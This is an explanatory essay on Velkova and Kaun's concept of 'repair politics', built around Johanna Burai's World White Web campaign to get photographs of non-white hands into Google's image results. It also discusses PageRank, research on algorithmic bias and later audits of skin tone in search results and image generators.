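# Velkova and Kaun on algorithmic resistance and the politics of repair

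## The article and the debate it answered

*Algorithmic resistance: media practices and the politics of repair* is an article by the media scholars Julia Velkova and Anne Kaun (2019) about what ordinary people can do when an algorithm produces biased results. They argue that users can improve a platform's results while working within it and by its rules. They call this partial, improvised correction "repair politics". Their main example is World White Web, a 2015 campaign by the Swedish designer Johanna Burai that brought photographs of non-white hands into Google's top image results.

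When the article came out, Velkova was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Helsinki, where she studied Nordic data centres, including the politics of their waste heat. Kaun was an associate professor of media and communication studies at Södertörn University in Stockholm. She worked on algorithmic culture and automation, and had published a history of media participation, *Crisis and Critique*, in 2016. Their article is media theory built around a case, and they ran no technical test of Google's ranking. They submitted it to *Information, Communication & Society* in November 2018. The journal published it online on 26 August 2019 and in print in 2021, so citations may give either year.

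### Bias in a search engine

A search engine finds pages that match a query and ranks them. The ranking matters a great deal because few people read past the first page. Researchers call it algorithmic bias when the output of such a system keeps favouring some groups or demeaning others, whether or not anyone at the company intended this.

Velkova and Kaun cite Safiya Noble's work as evidence of the harm. Noble writes in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that a friend suggested in 2009 that she google "black girls", and the results stunned her. Two years later she searched for the same words while looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page full of pornography with the children a few feet away. She had thought her search history, heavy with Black feminist writing, would have changed the results by then, but it hadn't. In an excerpt from the book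 in Time, she points out that she hadn't typed any word like "porn" or "sex". According to her account in The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*, the top hit in September 2011 was a pornographic site, followed by more pornographic sites and a rock band of white British men called Black Girls.

Noble explains the ranking by what people click on, which helps decide which results rise, and by advertisers, who pay to appear beside particular words. For years the advertising around "black girls" was sexual, and Google did not block explicit material from its advertising service until 2014. A ranking built this way reproduces the standing that a group already has. But Noble argues that a search engine does more than reflect public opinion. In 2013 a United Nations campaign placed Google's suggested endings for phrases such as "women should" over the mouths of women of colour, to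 show how sexist public opinion still was. She objects that the campaign blamed the people who search and excused the search engine.

Noble acknowledges the main limit of her evidence, which is that search results change all the time, so a study of the years 2009 to 2015 was bound to become history. Her screenshots also record what one researcher saw on particular days, not how often other people saw the same thing. Some of the results later improved. About five months after she wrote about "black girls" in *Bitch Magazine* in 2012, she noticed that Google had changed its algorithm to some degree, though she does not claim credit for the change. In June 2016 a Virginia teenager, Kabir Ali, posted a video in which a search for "three black teenagers" brought up mug shots while "three white teenagers" brought up wholesome pictures. The video went viral within 48 hours, and those results changed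 too.

So Google could change what it showed, perhaps in response to embarrassing publicity. Noble was pessimistic about whether users could change the results without waiting for the company. Even with much better knowledge of algorithms, she wrote, "we still could not intervene in these private, corporate platforms". Velkova and Kaun cite her book on the harm, but their argument contradicts hers on whether users can intervene.

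### The case for powerlessness

Noble's book belongs to critical algorithm studies, which is research in the social sciences and humanities on algorithms as social and political things. Textbooks define an algorithm as a set of defined steps that turns an input into an output. In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, Kitchin (2016) surveyed the field and explained why its scholars find this definition too narrow. Somebody has to translate a task into steps, and the translation depends on judgement, the available data, legal requirements and, often, the aim of making money. These scholars worried mostly about algorithmic power, the capacity of automated ranking, sorting and deciding to shape what people see and how they are treated.

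The sociologist Scott Lash gave the most sweeping version of the worry. Cultural theorists had long explained power as hegemony, in which a dominant group rules largely by getting others to accept its norms. In *Power after Hegemony*, Lash (2007) argued that this "power over" people was giving way to a power that works from within, and that politics was moving from norms to facts. This shift would make resistance harder, because people can dispute a norm, or organise against the group that gains from it, much more easily than they can dispute a fact.

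Some rules regulate conduct, as a speed limit does, and others constitute an activity, as the rules of chess do. Lash added generative rules, which sit inside software and produce the situations that people find themselves in. In a passage that Kitchin quotes at length, he described them as "virtuals that generate a whole variety of actuals". Drivers know the speed limit and can break it or campaign against it, but someone reading a page of search results doesn't see the rules that produced them.

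Velkova and Kaun take Lash to mean that power has become "ontological", a part of what things are, so that the older ways of fighting a hegemony become less effective. This theoretical argument still leaves room for resistance, because an algorithm's rules may stay hidden while its results are visible, as they were on Noble's screen.

Other scholars wrote about how well hidden the rules are. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that outsiders can see some of what goes into a system and what comes out, but very little of what happens in between. According to Kitchin, companies guard their code because it gives them an advantage over competitors. A researcher who did gain access would typically find hundreds of algorithms combined by many people, and Kitchin doubts that any one programmer fully understands a large system. Google or Facebook may also run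 dozens of versions of an algorithm at once, so a user might encounter a different one five seconds later. Testing a system from outside, by entering queries and comparing the answers, yields only "fuzzy glimpses" of how it works. Someone trying to change a result may therefore find a trick that works without knowing why, and the trick may stop working without notice.

But one reason Kitchin gives for the secrecy is that companies want to limit users' ability to game the system, which suggests that some users can.

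Opacity matters more because many people can't simply ignore the ranking. Bucher (2012) showed why in *Want to be on the top?*, a study of EdgeRank, the algorithm that then selected posts for Facebook's News Feed. EdgeRank treated each like or comment on a post as an "edge" and multiplied three scores for it: how close the viewer was to the person who had posted, how much weight Facebook gave to that type of interaction, and how recent it was. Posts with a higher rank were more likely to appear.

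For two months in 2011, Bucher compared everything that reached her own Facebook account with what appeared in the edited feed, Top News. On one day in April, 280 posts came in, and Top News showed 45. Some of those 45 were items Facebook had compiled from friends' likes and comments. After allowing for them, she estimated that a post had a 12 per cent chance of appearing. Friends' posts without likes or comments rarely did. One profile is a small sample, and Bucher concedes that the exact percentage remains unclear, but her argument depends only on the fact that visibility was scarce and went to posts with a lot of interaction.

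Bucher then reversed an idea of Michel Foucault's. Foucault took the Panopticon, a design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, as a model of power that makes people police themselves. Bucher argued that people on Facebook fear the opposite, that nobody will see them, and she called this the "threat of invisibility". Being seen is the reward for taking part, so people take part in the ways that the software counts. This is a problem for anyone who hopes for resistance, because a user who refuses the rules just drops out of sight.

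Velkova and Kaun accept most of this. They too see algorithmic power as chiefly power over what becomes visible, and they call the struggle over it a politics of attention. They cite the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's comparison of algorithms to publishers, libraries and broadcasters, which also amplify some voices and suppress others. The public has long criticised such institutions, and Velkova and Kaun see no reason to exempt algorithms.

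### Users who act back

Bucher's article already contained part of a reply. She wrote that EdgeRank did not merely act on users from above, because what it did with her posts depended on her and on how she interacted with her friends. Later researchers examined what users made of that position.

For *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Motahhare Eslami, Karrie Karahalios and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users, showing them alternative versions of what the feed might contain. They identified ten "folk theories", or informal explanations of how posts come to appear. One of them, the "personal engagement" theory, ties what people see to what they like and click. Even if a folk theory is wrong in its details, it can give users something to try. Someone who believes that likes train the feed can start liking things on purpose. Velkova and Kaun draw from this study the idea that the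 user and the feed train each other. In *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) drew on tweets and interviews with 25 ordinary users, and she too concluded that how people think about Facebook's algorithm helps to shape it.

Many users, however, had no theory. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, reported that people are often unaware that algorithms select what they see. Joho the Blog's liveblog of Karrie Karahalios (2017), which its writer admits is a loose paraphrase, reports her as saying that 38 per cent knew in 2012. People can't set out to resist a ranking they don't know exists, which limits any hopeful account of users.

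People whose income depends on attention are better informed. Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, analysed online discussions among Instagram influencers and found that their pursuit of influence resembles a game built around the "rules" encoded in the platform's algorithms. Velkova and Kaun add that influencers often feel obliged to learn how the algorithms work in order to play. Businesses hire specialists for the same purpose. Search engine optimisers try to move a client's pages higher in the results, and by 2012 a similar trade existed for Facebook. When Bucher searched Google for "EdgeRank", nearly all of the first twenty results came from marketers and other online businesses.

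This is good evidence that outsiders can change a ranking without altering its code. It is weaker evidence of resistance, because influencers and marketers mostly don't object to the ranking and only want a better place in it. The closest example to a political one in Velkova and Kaun's survey is a case from Gillespie, in which activists kept an alternative meaning of a US politician's name in Google's search results for more than a decade.

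Velkova and Kaun wrote that most research had dealt with harms such as bias and the lack of accountability, while "little has been said about the possibilities of users to resist algorithmic power". This fairly describes the field's emphasis, but the gap was narrower than it sounds. Their own survey cites around half a dozen studies of users acting on algorithms. Kitchin had already called for research on how people "resist, subvert and transgress against the work of algorithms", a line that Velkova and Kaun quote with a reference to another scholar, Kubitschko. In November 2018, the month they submitted their article, Witzenberger's *The Hyperdodge* (2018) used ten in-depth interviews to theorise how everyday users resist algorithms. It drew on Michel de Certeau, a theorist of everyday life on whom Velkova and Kaun also rely. There was still little work on people with no commercial stake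 or special access who tried to change what an algorithm showed to everybody else.

Some theorists doubted that such people could achieve anything. Velkova and Kaun cite Ned Rossiter and Soenke Zehle, who asked in 2015 what political action could consist of once systems of calculation treat disruption as a normal condition and absorb it. Velkova and Kaun thought this was a good question but were unwilling to assume a gloomy answer. They asked their own version about everyday media users: "Are they so powerless against the workings of algorithms?"

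## How six photographs reached the top of Google's image results

Johanna Burai was in her final year at Beckmans College of Design in Stockholm when she needed a picture of a hand for an assignment. She searched Google Images for "hand" and got white hands and pictograms. At first she thought Google was tailoring the results to someone in Sweden, so she asked a friend in South Africa to run the same search. According to Velkova and Kaun, the friend got identical results.

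Next she searched for "black hand", which returned mostly drawings and pictograms, and "African hand", which returned white hands holding black ones or stretching towards them. In the BBC's *How a designer took on Google over the 'world white web'*, from 2016, she calls these pictures "very racist" and describes white hands reaching down from above as if to help. Searching for just "foot" or "nose" also returned images of white skin, and Jama (2015), in *Swedish design student wants to diversify the 'World White Web'*, reports the same for "arm" and "leg".

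The Fader's *World White Web Wants To End Discriminatory Search Results* (2015) dates the first search to autumn 2014. By the following spring, Burai had turned the problem into her final project. She photographed the hands of non-white friends, chose six pictures, and asked a few people in search optimisation how to get the pictures to the top of the results.

They told her it was nearly impossible, and that many websites Google ranked highly would have to upload the pictures without changing the file names. Large international news outlets such as The Guardian and the BBC would help most, and local news much less.

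Burai launched her site in May 2015. She chose a .net address over a Swedish one, presumably to avoid looking local, and wrote a press release about Google's discriminatory results. A few friends spread the word on Twitter and Facebook. Visitors could share each photograph with a button. Burai also asked anyone who wrote for a newspaper or blog to upload the pictures and link back to her site, according to The Independent's *Google Images campaign wants search engine to stop seeing white skin*. In Search Engine Watch's *"World White Web" Seeks to Diversify Google Image Search*, she said she expected to wait at least three weeks for results.

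The press covered the project within days. The Fader published its report on 20 May. On 25 May The Next Web's *World White Web project wants to make Google's search results more diverse* (2015) reported over 2,000 Facebook shares, and three days later the American public broadcaster PBS ran Jama's piece. The culture magazine Dazed republished all six photographs. BuzzFeed also covered the project, Al Jazeera made a 30-minute programme about racial bias in technology, and Swedish public broadcasters interviewed Burai.

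Velkova and Kaun report that several of the photographs climbed to the top results for "hand" within months. Burai told them that different pictures ranked highest at different times, but that some of the six were usually in the top ten. She said "Together, we can change Google" in a lecture to students at a Swedish university.

### PageRank, and what it leaves out

Velkova and Kaun explain the success by PageRank, the method of scoring web pages on which Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, built their search engine. PageRank treats a link as a vote, and a vote from an important page counts for more. The tutorial site Lucidar gives the formula as Brin and Page wrote it:

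PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

PR(A) is the score of page A. Pages T1 to Tn link to A, and C is the number of outgoing links on each of those pages, so a page divides its score among the pages it links to. Brin and Page pictured someone clicking around the web at random. The number d, usually 0.85, is the chance that this person follows a link instead of jumping to an unrelated page. Since every score depends on other scores, a computer starts with guesses and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

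An invented example shows why the specialists sent Burai to the big news sites. A new page with no links to it scores 0.15. If a page on a small blog scores 0.2 and has 20 outgoing links, a link from it adds 0.85 × 0.2 ÷ 20, or 0.0085. If a page on a major news site scores 50 and has 100 outgoing links, a link from it adds 0.85 × 50 ÷ 100, or 0.425, as much as links from fifty such blog pages. If the news page had 1,000 outgoing links, a link from it would add only as much as links from five of them.

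But PageRank scores pages, and Burai wanted to raise the ranking of images. Early image search relied mostly on text. *From authority to similarity* (Pearce, Borie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Google ranks images, quotes computer scientists who explained in 2004 that search engines used an image's file name and the text near it. More than half of the results typically looked unrelated to the query. The reliance on text probably explains the advice about file names, since a newspaper that renamed a file would have removed one of the few clues to what the picture showed.

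Researchers were already working on ranking images by their visual content. In *VisualRank*, Baluja and Jing (2008) describe a system that compares the images found for a query and treats a strong resemblance between two of them as a link. It then runs PageRank on this network, so an image ranks higher if it resembles many others, especially ones that themselves resemble many. They tested the system on product searches. Pearce and colleagues note that Google has since acknowledged using computer vision in its image rankings, but has published no account of Google Images comparable to Brin and Page's paper on web search.

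Google told the BBC that its algorithms used more than 200 signals, and nobody outside Google can say how much PageRank mattered in 2015. Links from news sites may have raised the ranking of Burai's own site and the photographs on it, which is how she explained her plan to Search Engine Watch. Or Google may have ranked the copies on the news sites highly because those sites already ranked highly. The number of copies may also have counted, since the BBC describes Google Images as showing the most used images on the internet. Velkova and Kaun don't distinguish between these explanations.

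### The campaign's debt to the press

Whichever route it was, the photographs probably reached the top largely because of news coverage. Velkova and Kaun point out that activists in the age of "participatory media" looked for alternative outlets to amplify marginal voices, whereas Burai needed established ones. Each news report publicised the bias, and those that included her photographs also changed the material from which Google drew its results. Velkova and Kaun suggest that resistance to algorithms may increasingly depend on collaboration with traditional media, and that newspapers and broadcasters should become more aware of their part in correcting what algorithms select.

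Mark Wright, who runs a search optimisation business, supports them. He told the BBC it was "virtually impossible" to get a picture into the top image results without a leading news site or Wikipedia.

Velkova and Kaun wrongly call The Fader the BBC's music community website. It is a separate publication, and it ran its own report on its own site. They seem to have mixed it up with Newsbeat, the BBC service that covered Burai in 2016. Two of her photographs were already in the top results by the time of the Newsbeat report, so that report can't have put them there. If news coverage did, it came from outlets that had reported earlier, such as The Independent, which Jama was already quoting on 28 May 2015.

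The argument still holds after the correction, since The Independent is a national newspaper. But the evidence can't show how much of the photographs' rise was due to newspapers and how much to everyone else. Burai told visitors that sharing on Facebook, Pinterest and Twitter could raise the ranking, and by 2016 more than 3,400 people had shared the site on Facebook. The press reports and the sharing happened at the same time, and each must have led to more of the other.

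### How strong the evidence is

The BBC's report is the best independent check on how Burai's pictures ranked. The BBC found two of them in the top results for "hand" and printed a screenshot. This fits Velkova and Kaun's statement that some of the pictures are usually in the top ten, but their statement covers several years and relies largely on what Burai told them. They published no record of the pictures' rankings by date, country or device.

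They also had nothing to compare with the results for "hand". Someone could have followed the results for "foot" over the same months, or posted six similar photographs without a press release. Without such a comparison, it is hard to rule out that Google changed something on its own, and the company told the BBC that it was constantly updating its systems.

I give that alternative explanation little weight. A student had just taken the pictures that rose, and had taken them for this purpose. A general change in how Google treated skin tone should also have lifted many other photographs of darker hands, including some on much better established sites. We can reasonably infer that the campaign got Burai's pictures to the top. It is much less certain how long they stayed there and how many people saw them. Velkova and Kaun expected that the change would probably not last, and they acknowledge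 that it did not affect any other search.

Burai's aims were only partly about rankings. She told the BBC that her main goal was to start a discussion and get white people to notice their privilege. By that standard, the press coverage was itself a result. It's Nice That's *Graphic designer Johanna Burai's work is as critical and politically charged as ever* reports that ArkDes in Stockholm later exhibited the project. Burai did not think Google was racist. She thought the results reflected a society in which people think of "a hand" as a white hand, and that users needed to change how they named the pictures they uploaded. Noble, who faulted the United Nations campaign for blaming users, would presumably have objected to this too.

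### Gretchen Andrew's paintings

Velkova and Kaun's second case is Gretchen Andrew, an American artist who gets her paintings into Google's image results. One series offered an alternative to the clinical pictures that dominated search results for "ovarian cancer". Burai described herself as a layperson, but Andrew had a degree in information systems and had worked briefly at Intuit and Google, according to Dhalla's *This Artist's Paintings Are Making the Internet More Open and Equal* (2018).

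Andrew plans where, when and by whom her images appear online. She posts on the question-and-answer site Quora and creates online events, within each site's terms of service. Whose Knowledge?'s *Meet the Artist Who's Hacking at Visibility and Knowledge With Art* (2018) describes this method and also uses it. The organisation, which campaigns for a wider range of knowledge online, placed her pictures next to the phrases "powerful person" and "perfect female body" and told readers it was doing so to help move them up the results. It reported that her drawings were appearing higher for "powerful person", a search that Western politicians and businessmen had dominated. For "perfect female body", only some drawings had begun to appear among the bikini photographs.

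Andrew had more success with her home town. Asymmetric's *Internet Imperialism* reports that a search for "Bow, New Hampshire" could bring up a page that looked much like a series of her paintings and drawings. Other artists were also working with search engines. The V&A's *Search Engine Art* (2018) introduces a publication about nine such artists, which the London museum made with Andrew.

The evidence is thinner than for Burai, since it comes from Andrew and people who were openly helping her. But it complicates the conclusion about the press, because her method relied more on posts, events and friendly websites than on newspapers. The difference may be due to competition. Few people are trying to rank for a small town in New Hampshire, so a modest number of well-placed pages may be enough, while ranking for a word like "hand" may require coverage in a national newspaper. This is an inference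 from a handful of searches, and nobody in these accounts tested it.

### Whether it would work now

Pearce and colleagues offer the best evidence on how the ranking has changed since. In June 2022 they ran two queries, "climate change" and "biodiversity loss", as if searching from Australia, Brazil, China, Mexico, the Netherlands and Nigeria, translating them where necessary. They stayed logged out to limit personalisation, and recorded the top 50 results from Google's web search and from Google Images.

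Well-known authorities did worse in the image results than in web search. For "climate change", the United Nations site appeared 16 times in web search and five times in Google Images. The pictures were very similar from country to country. Five images, including a cartoon Earth and an Earth held in a hand, filled 29 of the 60 top-ten places for "climate change". For "biodiversity loss", five images filled 16 of the 60. Pearce and colleagues conclude that Google Images has moved from ranking by authority towards ranking by similarity, although they think authority still plays some part.

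If they are right, links from major news sites should now help a campaign like Burai's less. A photograph that looks unlike the usual results might also be at a disadvantage, depending on which features the system compares. Copying may still work, though, because pictures that appeared on many different websites did very well in the same study. But those pictures could have spread because they ranked highly, since people copy the pictures that Google shows them first.

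All of this is extrapolation from environmental topics to hands. Pearce and colleagues did not test body parts, and they warn that institutions supply many of the standard images for the issues they chose. They also inferred the ranking method from its results, using Google's own image-labelling software as a guide. The Guardian and The New York Times were still among the most frequent sources of images for "biodiversity loss". Google has said that it gives a page's authority more weight in image search than it used to.

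Google has also changed, or at least promised to change, the results that Burai complained about. In 2022 it adopted the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a set of ten shades developed with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk. It added a skin-tone filter to image searches about makeup and said it was introducing a greater range of skin tones in broad searches about people. It also planned to use the scale to help rank images and to create a standard way for websites to label skin tone and hair. Google did not mention Burai in the announcement or give before-and-after figures for search, so the announcement is not evidence that her campaign caused the change. Some critics object that companies absorb criticism by turning it into design fixes. The changes also make a repeat of her experiment harder to interpret, because a photograph of a brown hand might now rise without any campaign.

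*Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) gives a rough idea of what needed changing. In December 2019, Celis and Keswani collected the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations and paid crowd workers to label them using the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. The workers labelled 52 per cent of the images as fair-skinned and 10 per cent as dark-skinned, and the rest had no skin-tone label. About one in six of the labelled images therefore showed dark skin.

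This is a baseline from before Google's changes, and repeating the audit would be the obvious way to measure their effect. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, reports that a study more recent than the audit, *Perceptions in Pixels* (2024), found that online images for generic searches about people still clustered around light skin, most often the second-lightest shade on the Monk scale. That study used different queries and a different scale, so comparing it with the audit can't show a trend. Skin tone labels are also less exact than they look. Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy*, point out that skin can look very different depending on the camera and the surroundings, and that raters have their own biases.

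Someone who needs a picture of a hand today may ask an image generator to make one instead of searching for it. Balestri generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using neutral prompts such as "a person", and software classified more than 96 per cent of the people as white. Google's model produced darker skin on average, between 4.2 and 5.1 on the Monk scale depending on the prompt, compared with about 3.5 for OpenAI's. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three other generators with 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, making 100 images for each. All three produced too few people classified as Black compared with US census figures. Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large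 Turbo the widest range. Both studies used software to classify people by race, and both examined faces, not hands. An image generator makes a new picture for each request, so it has no list of results in which a campaigner could push six photographs to the top.

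## How the article builds its concept of repair

Six photographs in the search results for one word are slim support for a claim about power, so Velkova and Kaun connect the two with ideas borrowed from five writers, none of whom was mainly concerned with search engines.

Velkova and Kaun start by treating an algorithm as a technology. They complain that few scholars in the debate did this and that most wrote about code, imaginaries or conduits of power. The word matters because research on technology since the 1980s had shown that people often use machines in ways the designers never planned. If a search engine is a technology, that research applies to it too.

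### What use can change

Raymond Williams, the cultural theorist, wrote in his 1974 book on television that practice is always "work on a material for a specific purpose", done under certain social conditions. The material limits what people can do, because its makers have built their commercial, political or military aims into it. But users bring their own purposes, so the material's design never completely determines how people use it. Burai's material was Google's image results, her purpose was to change whose hands appeared in them, and her conditions included a press willing to write about racism.

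Velkova and Kaun follow the sociologist Nick Couldry in defining media practice as what people do in relation to media in the settings where they act. The definition is broad enough to cover both searching for a picture of a hand and persuading a newspaper to publish one. This lets them count a press release as a way of acting on an algorithm.

An unexpected use of technology is not necessarily political, so Velkova and Kaun turn to Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, to explain what makes it so. Feenberg argues that capitalist ideas about organising work are built into machines, so changing who owns the machines would not remove the power in them. He calls the struggle over this power "technical politics", meaning attempts to subvert the procedures and designs that structure daily life. Feenberg helps them answer Lash because he also places power inside technology but still looks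 to the people who resist it. Velkova and Kaun conclude that Burai practised technical politics because she subverted the rationality embedded in the algorithm.

That seems too strong. Feenberg's fuller definition includes significant consequences for major technical institutions and for how ordinary people understand themselves. Burai may have had some effect on people's self-understanding, but there is no sign that she had significant consequences for major technical institutions. Her plan also depended on Google giving more weight to large, well-connected sites, a rule she used cleverly but did not change.

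### Resistance that conforms

The political scientist James Scott spent two years in a Malaysian rice-farming village for *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). The poor there rarely defied the rich openly. They dragged their feet, pilfered and gossiped, while keeping up what Scott calls "calculated conformity" in public. Velkova and Kaun take from him the idea that people can comply with a system and still test its limits. Burai complied with Google's ranking while testing whether the hands in its results had to stay white.

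Velkova and Kaun acknowledge that a Malaysian village is very different from a search engine, but their reading of Scott is also a problem. They present resistance in his account as mostly unorganised, individual, opportunistic and self-indulgent, and as an accommodation with the system. In his 1989 essay *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, Scott attributes nearly the same list to his critics and disputes much of it. Poachers depend on neighbours who keep quiet, so poaching is less individual than it looks. Small acts also add up. When the Malaysian authorities took over the Islamic tithe, a tax of one tenth of the harvest, farmers under-reported their land and handed over damp rice mixed with straw and stones. They held no demonstrations, but in Scott's local sample the state received less than a fifth of what the law required.

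Burai's campaign fits this pattern poorly. The farmers acted quietly and in large numbers, and kept something back from the state, whereas Burai ran a single campaign, sought all the publicity she could get, and gave Google pictures it lacked. Her campaign is closer to another kind of politics Scott describes, public symbolic acts such as hunger strikes or wearing black armbands. He says such acts "fail unless they gain attention", as hers certainly would have.

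The narrower point that accommodation doesn't rule out resistance still holds. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment of Scott's work, likewise credits him with showing that the bar for resistance should not be too high, and calls for more research on outcomes. Thought Provokers' *Revisiting Scott's (1985) Weapons of the Weak* quotes Scott's own warning against romanticising these methods, which he thought were unlikely to have more than a marginal effect on exploitation.

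Michel de Certeau's concept of a tactic explains why any gain might be temporary. A tactic is an opportunistic move by people with no base of their own, on ground that someone else controls. They act "blow by blow" and have nowhere to store what they win. Burai could get her photographs into Google's results, but she had no means of keeping them there. Velkova and Kaun also call her campaign incidental and largely spontaneous. This understates how deliberate it was, since she had consulted specialists and planned around their advice. Their argument doesn't need the campaign to be spontaneous, because de Certeau's tactics can be carefully calculated.

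### Repair and its aftermath

The article's concept of repair comes from Steven Jackson's 2014 chapter *Rethinking Repair*. Jackson, who studies information technology at Cornell, asks what scholars would notice if they started from breakdown and decay instead of invention. One of his examples is shipbreaking on the beaches of Bangladesh, where workers with blowtorches take ocean freighters apart in weeks. People picture great ships at their launch or in battle and seldom think about what happened to them afterwards.

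Jackson writes that repair occupies an "aftermath", at the margins and breakpoints of systems as they age. He argues that breakdown can reveal workings, and politics, that stay hidden while a system runs smoothly. For him the aftermath never ends, because things are always breaking. Velkova and Kaun use the word more narrowly, for the time after a system has produced its results, when its faults show and repair begins. For a search engine, that is after Google has gathered and ranked its material. Burai began at this point, with a page of white hands already on her screen. Since engineers keep changing the algorithm, anyone who resists it has to keep adapting.

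Repair politics is the partial, improvised correction of an algorithm's biased output, made from within the system and without changing its code. It is a form of complicit resistance, in which people accept a system's rules and use them for ends its designers did not intend. Velkova and Kaun don't separate the two ideas, but complicit resistance need not correct a bias. Gretchen Andrew, for example, used Google's rules for her own purposes through her pictures of Bow, New Hampshire, but it is hard to say what bias they corrected.

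Velkova and Kaun use repair as a metaphor for correcting something that people perceive as broken, and they describe the tactic as reformist rather than revolutionary. They admit that changing one set of results for one query may look insignificant, but argue that the press attention makes it a stronger intervention than it seems.

The repair metaphor hides a difference in how much the repairer can learn. In *Working Relations*, Jackson (2026) describes sewing an umbrella's cloth back onto its frame. He could see what was wrong and learned something about umbrellas by fixing it. Burai saw that her photographs had risen but couldn't tell which part of the ranking had lifted them, so her success is a poor guide for the next person who tries.

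Repair differs from the alternatives that Velkova and Kaun name. Activists who build alternative media, as the Indignados protesters in Spain did with their own websites and social networks, leave the dominant platform's results unchanged, whereas Burai worked on the platform that people already used. Hacking can mean breaking into or altering a system, and she did neither. Obfuscation means feeding a system misleading data, usually to hide information about someone. Burai's data was accurate, since the files showed hands and she wanted Google to recognise them as hands.

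Regulation puts the obligation on the company. In *Algorithmically recognizable*, Gillespie (2017) mentions the European "right to be forgotten", which requires search engines to remove certain outdated or inaccurate links from the results for a person's name. Such a rule covers everyone who qualifies, while a repair covers one query. Velkova and Kaun don't argue that repair is better than any of these.

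### A favour to Google

Burai arguably helped Google. She improved its image search without pay, and by campaigning she signalled that a place in its results was worth fighting for. A campaign that leaves a company with a better product and just as much power may not count as resistance.

Velkova and Kaun reply that image search is now so embedded in everyday media that conventional resistance is very difficult, if not impossible. Scott answered his critics similarly, granting that the charge of accommodation had "some merit" but noting that peasants could be killed for open defiance. He argued that scholars who count only open defiance as resistance may just be measuring how severe the repression is.

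Scott's answer doesn't apply to Burai in Stockholm, who would have run no comparable risk by boycotting Google or protesting outside its offices. But a boycott by one student would have achieved nothing. That is a good reason to choose a tactic that works, but a weaker excuse for complicity than mortal danger.

The objection is much weaker once we ask what she was resisting. Her campaign plainly resisted a picture of the world in which a hand is a white hand, though she didn't oppose Google's position as the company that ranks the pictures and may have strengthened it slightly. Velkova and Kaun have good grounds for calling the campaign resistance to that picture, but they go beyond their evidence when they say that she subverted the algorithm's rationality. Jackson's later essay makes her compromise somewhat less troubling, since he says that the relations people form by working on things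 are "never pure". But he admits that this gives little help in judging particular cases, so we can't use it to decide when a compromise has gone too far.

### Who decides what is broken

Velkova and Kaun put "brokenness" in quotation marks and treat it as something people perceive, so they avoid claiming that Google's code malfunctioned. A torn umbrella is clearly broken, but Google's ranking may have been working as its engineers intended when it returned the pictures of hands that websites used most. Velkova and Kaun don't say whose perception should count.

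The best test is the campaign against Rick Santorum, which Velkova and Kaun cite only in passing and Gillespie studies in detail. In 2003 Santorum, then a US senator, put homosexuality in the same category as incest and sex with animals. Dan Savage, a sex columnist, asked his readers to invent a sexual meaning for the senator's name. Readers sent in more than 3,000 suggestions and voted on them. Savage posted the winner at spreadingsantorum.com, making the name a crude term for a by-product of anal sex.

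Readers, bloggers and journalists linked to Savage's page, and it quickly became Google's top result for "Santorum", above the senator's official site. It reached anyone who looked up the senator, unlike an earlier prank that had made George W. Bush's biography the top result for "miserable failure", which reached only people who knew to search for that phrase.

In September 2011, while running for president, Santorum asked Google to remove the page. Google refused, saying that its system was working and that its results reflected what was on the web. Its head of communications added that some people evidently found the page the best answer to their question. Gillespie points out that this may have been literally true, because some people typing "santorum" were looking for Savage's definition, and for them the result that outraged the senator was the right one.

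In late February 2012 the page dropped off Google's first page of results, around the time Google announced 40 changes to its algorithm. A Google representative told the search journalist Danny Sullivan that changes to the filter for adult content were responsible. Others doubted this, because the Urban Dictionary entry with the same wording had moved into first place. Gillespie thinks that Google probably did not target Savage, and he finds this more troubling than deliberate targeting. To filter adult pages or favour official ones, Google has to make assumptions about what good public discussion looks like. Those assumptions can remove a political protest that nobody at the company was thinking about, so in practice Google makes the final decision about what is broken.

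Burai's case is easier than Savage's. Most people in the world do not have white hands, so a page of white hands is a misleading result for a search for "hand". Velkova and Kaun could have used accuracy as their standard, but they appeal to balanced representation without defining it. Accuracy would not settle every case either, since it does not clearly determine how prominent a satirical attack on a politician should be.

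### Whose job is it?

Velkova and Kaun deny that users alone are responsible for correcting biased systems. Yet they say that the complexity of these systems makes the user "an equally important figure" in finding bias and acting on it. Users may well be the first to notice a biased result, but only Google can change its results directly.

Gillespie gives an example from 2009, when a racist picture of Michelle Obama was Google's top image result for her name. Google first refused to remove the picture, but took it out of its index after further criticism. Burai needed months and an international press campaign to achieve what Google did with one decision. The episode also suggests that ordinary protest against Google has a better chance of working than Velkova and Kaun believe. But it is unreliable. In 2004, Google refused to alter its results when an antisemitic site ranked first for "Jew".

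Repair by users is also hard to scale. "Foot" and "nose" would each have needed their own photographs and publicity, and journalists would presumably have lost interest long before the campaigners had covered every such word. Velkova and Kaun urge newspapers and broadcasters to take on some of the work, but they say little about what Google should do.

### The same technique for any cause

Velkova and Kaun warn that people could use the politics of attention to strengthen existing biases or amplify violence and extremism, and write that it is "yet to be seen" how this might play out. Gillespie's article, which they cite, describes a case that had already happened. In 1999 the white supremacist group Stormfront acquired the address martinlutherking.org and posted a slanderous attack on King that at first looked like an encyclopedia entry. For years it was Google's top result for "Martin Luther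 King Jr", and it was still on the first page when Gillespie wrote. Gillespie considers Savage's campaign closer in its tactics, though not in its politics, to Stormfront's than to the "miserable failure" prank.

Jackson had also warned that repair can serve antidemocratic projects. He cited the routines that sustained the Nazi war machine and made its atrocities seem normal.

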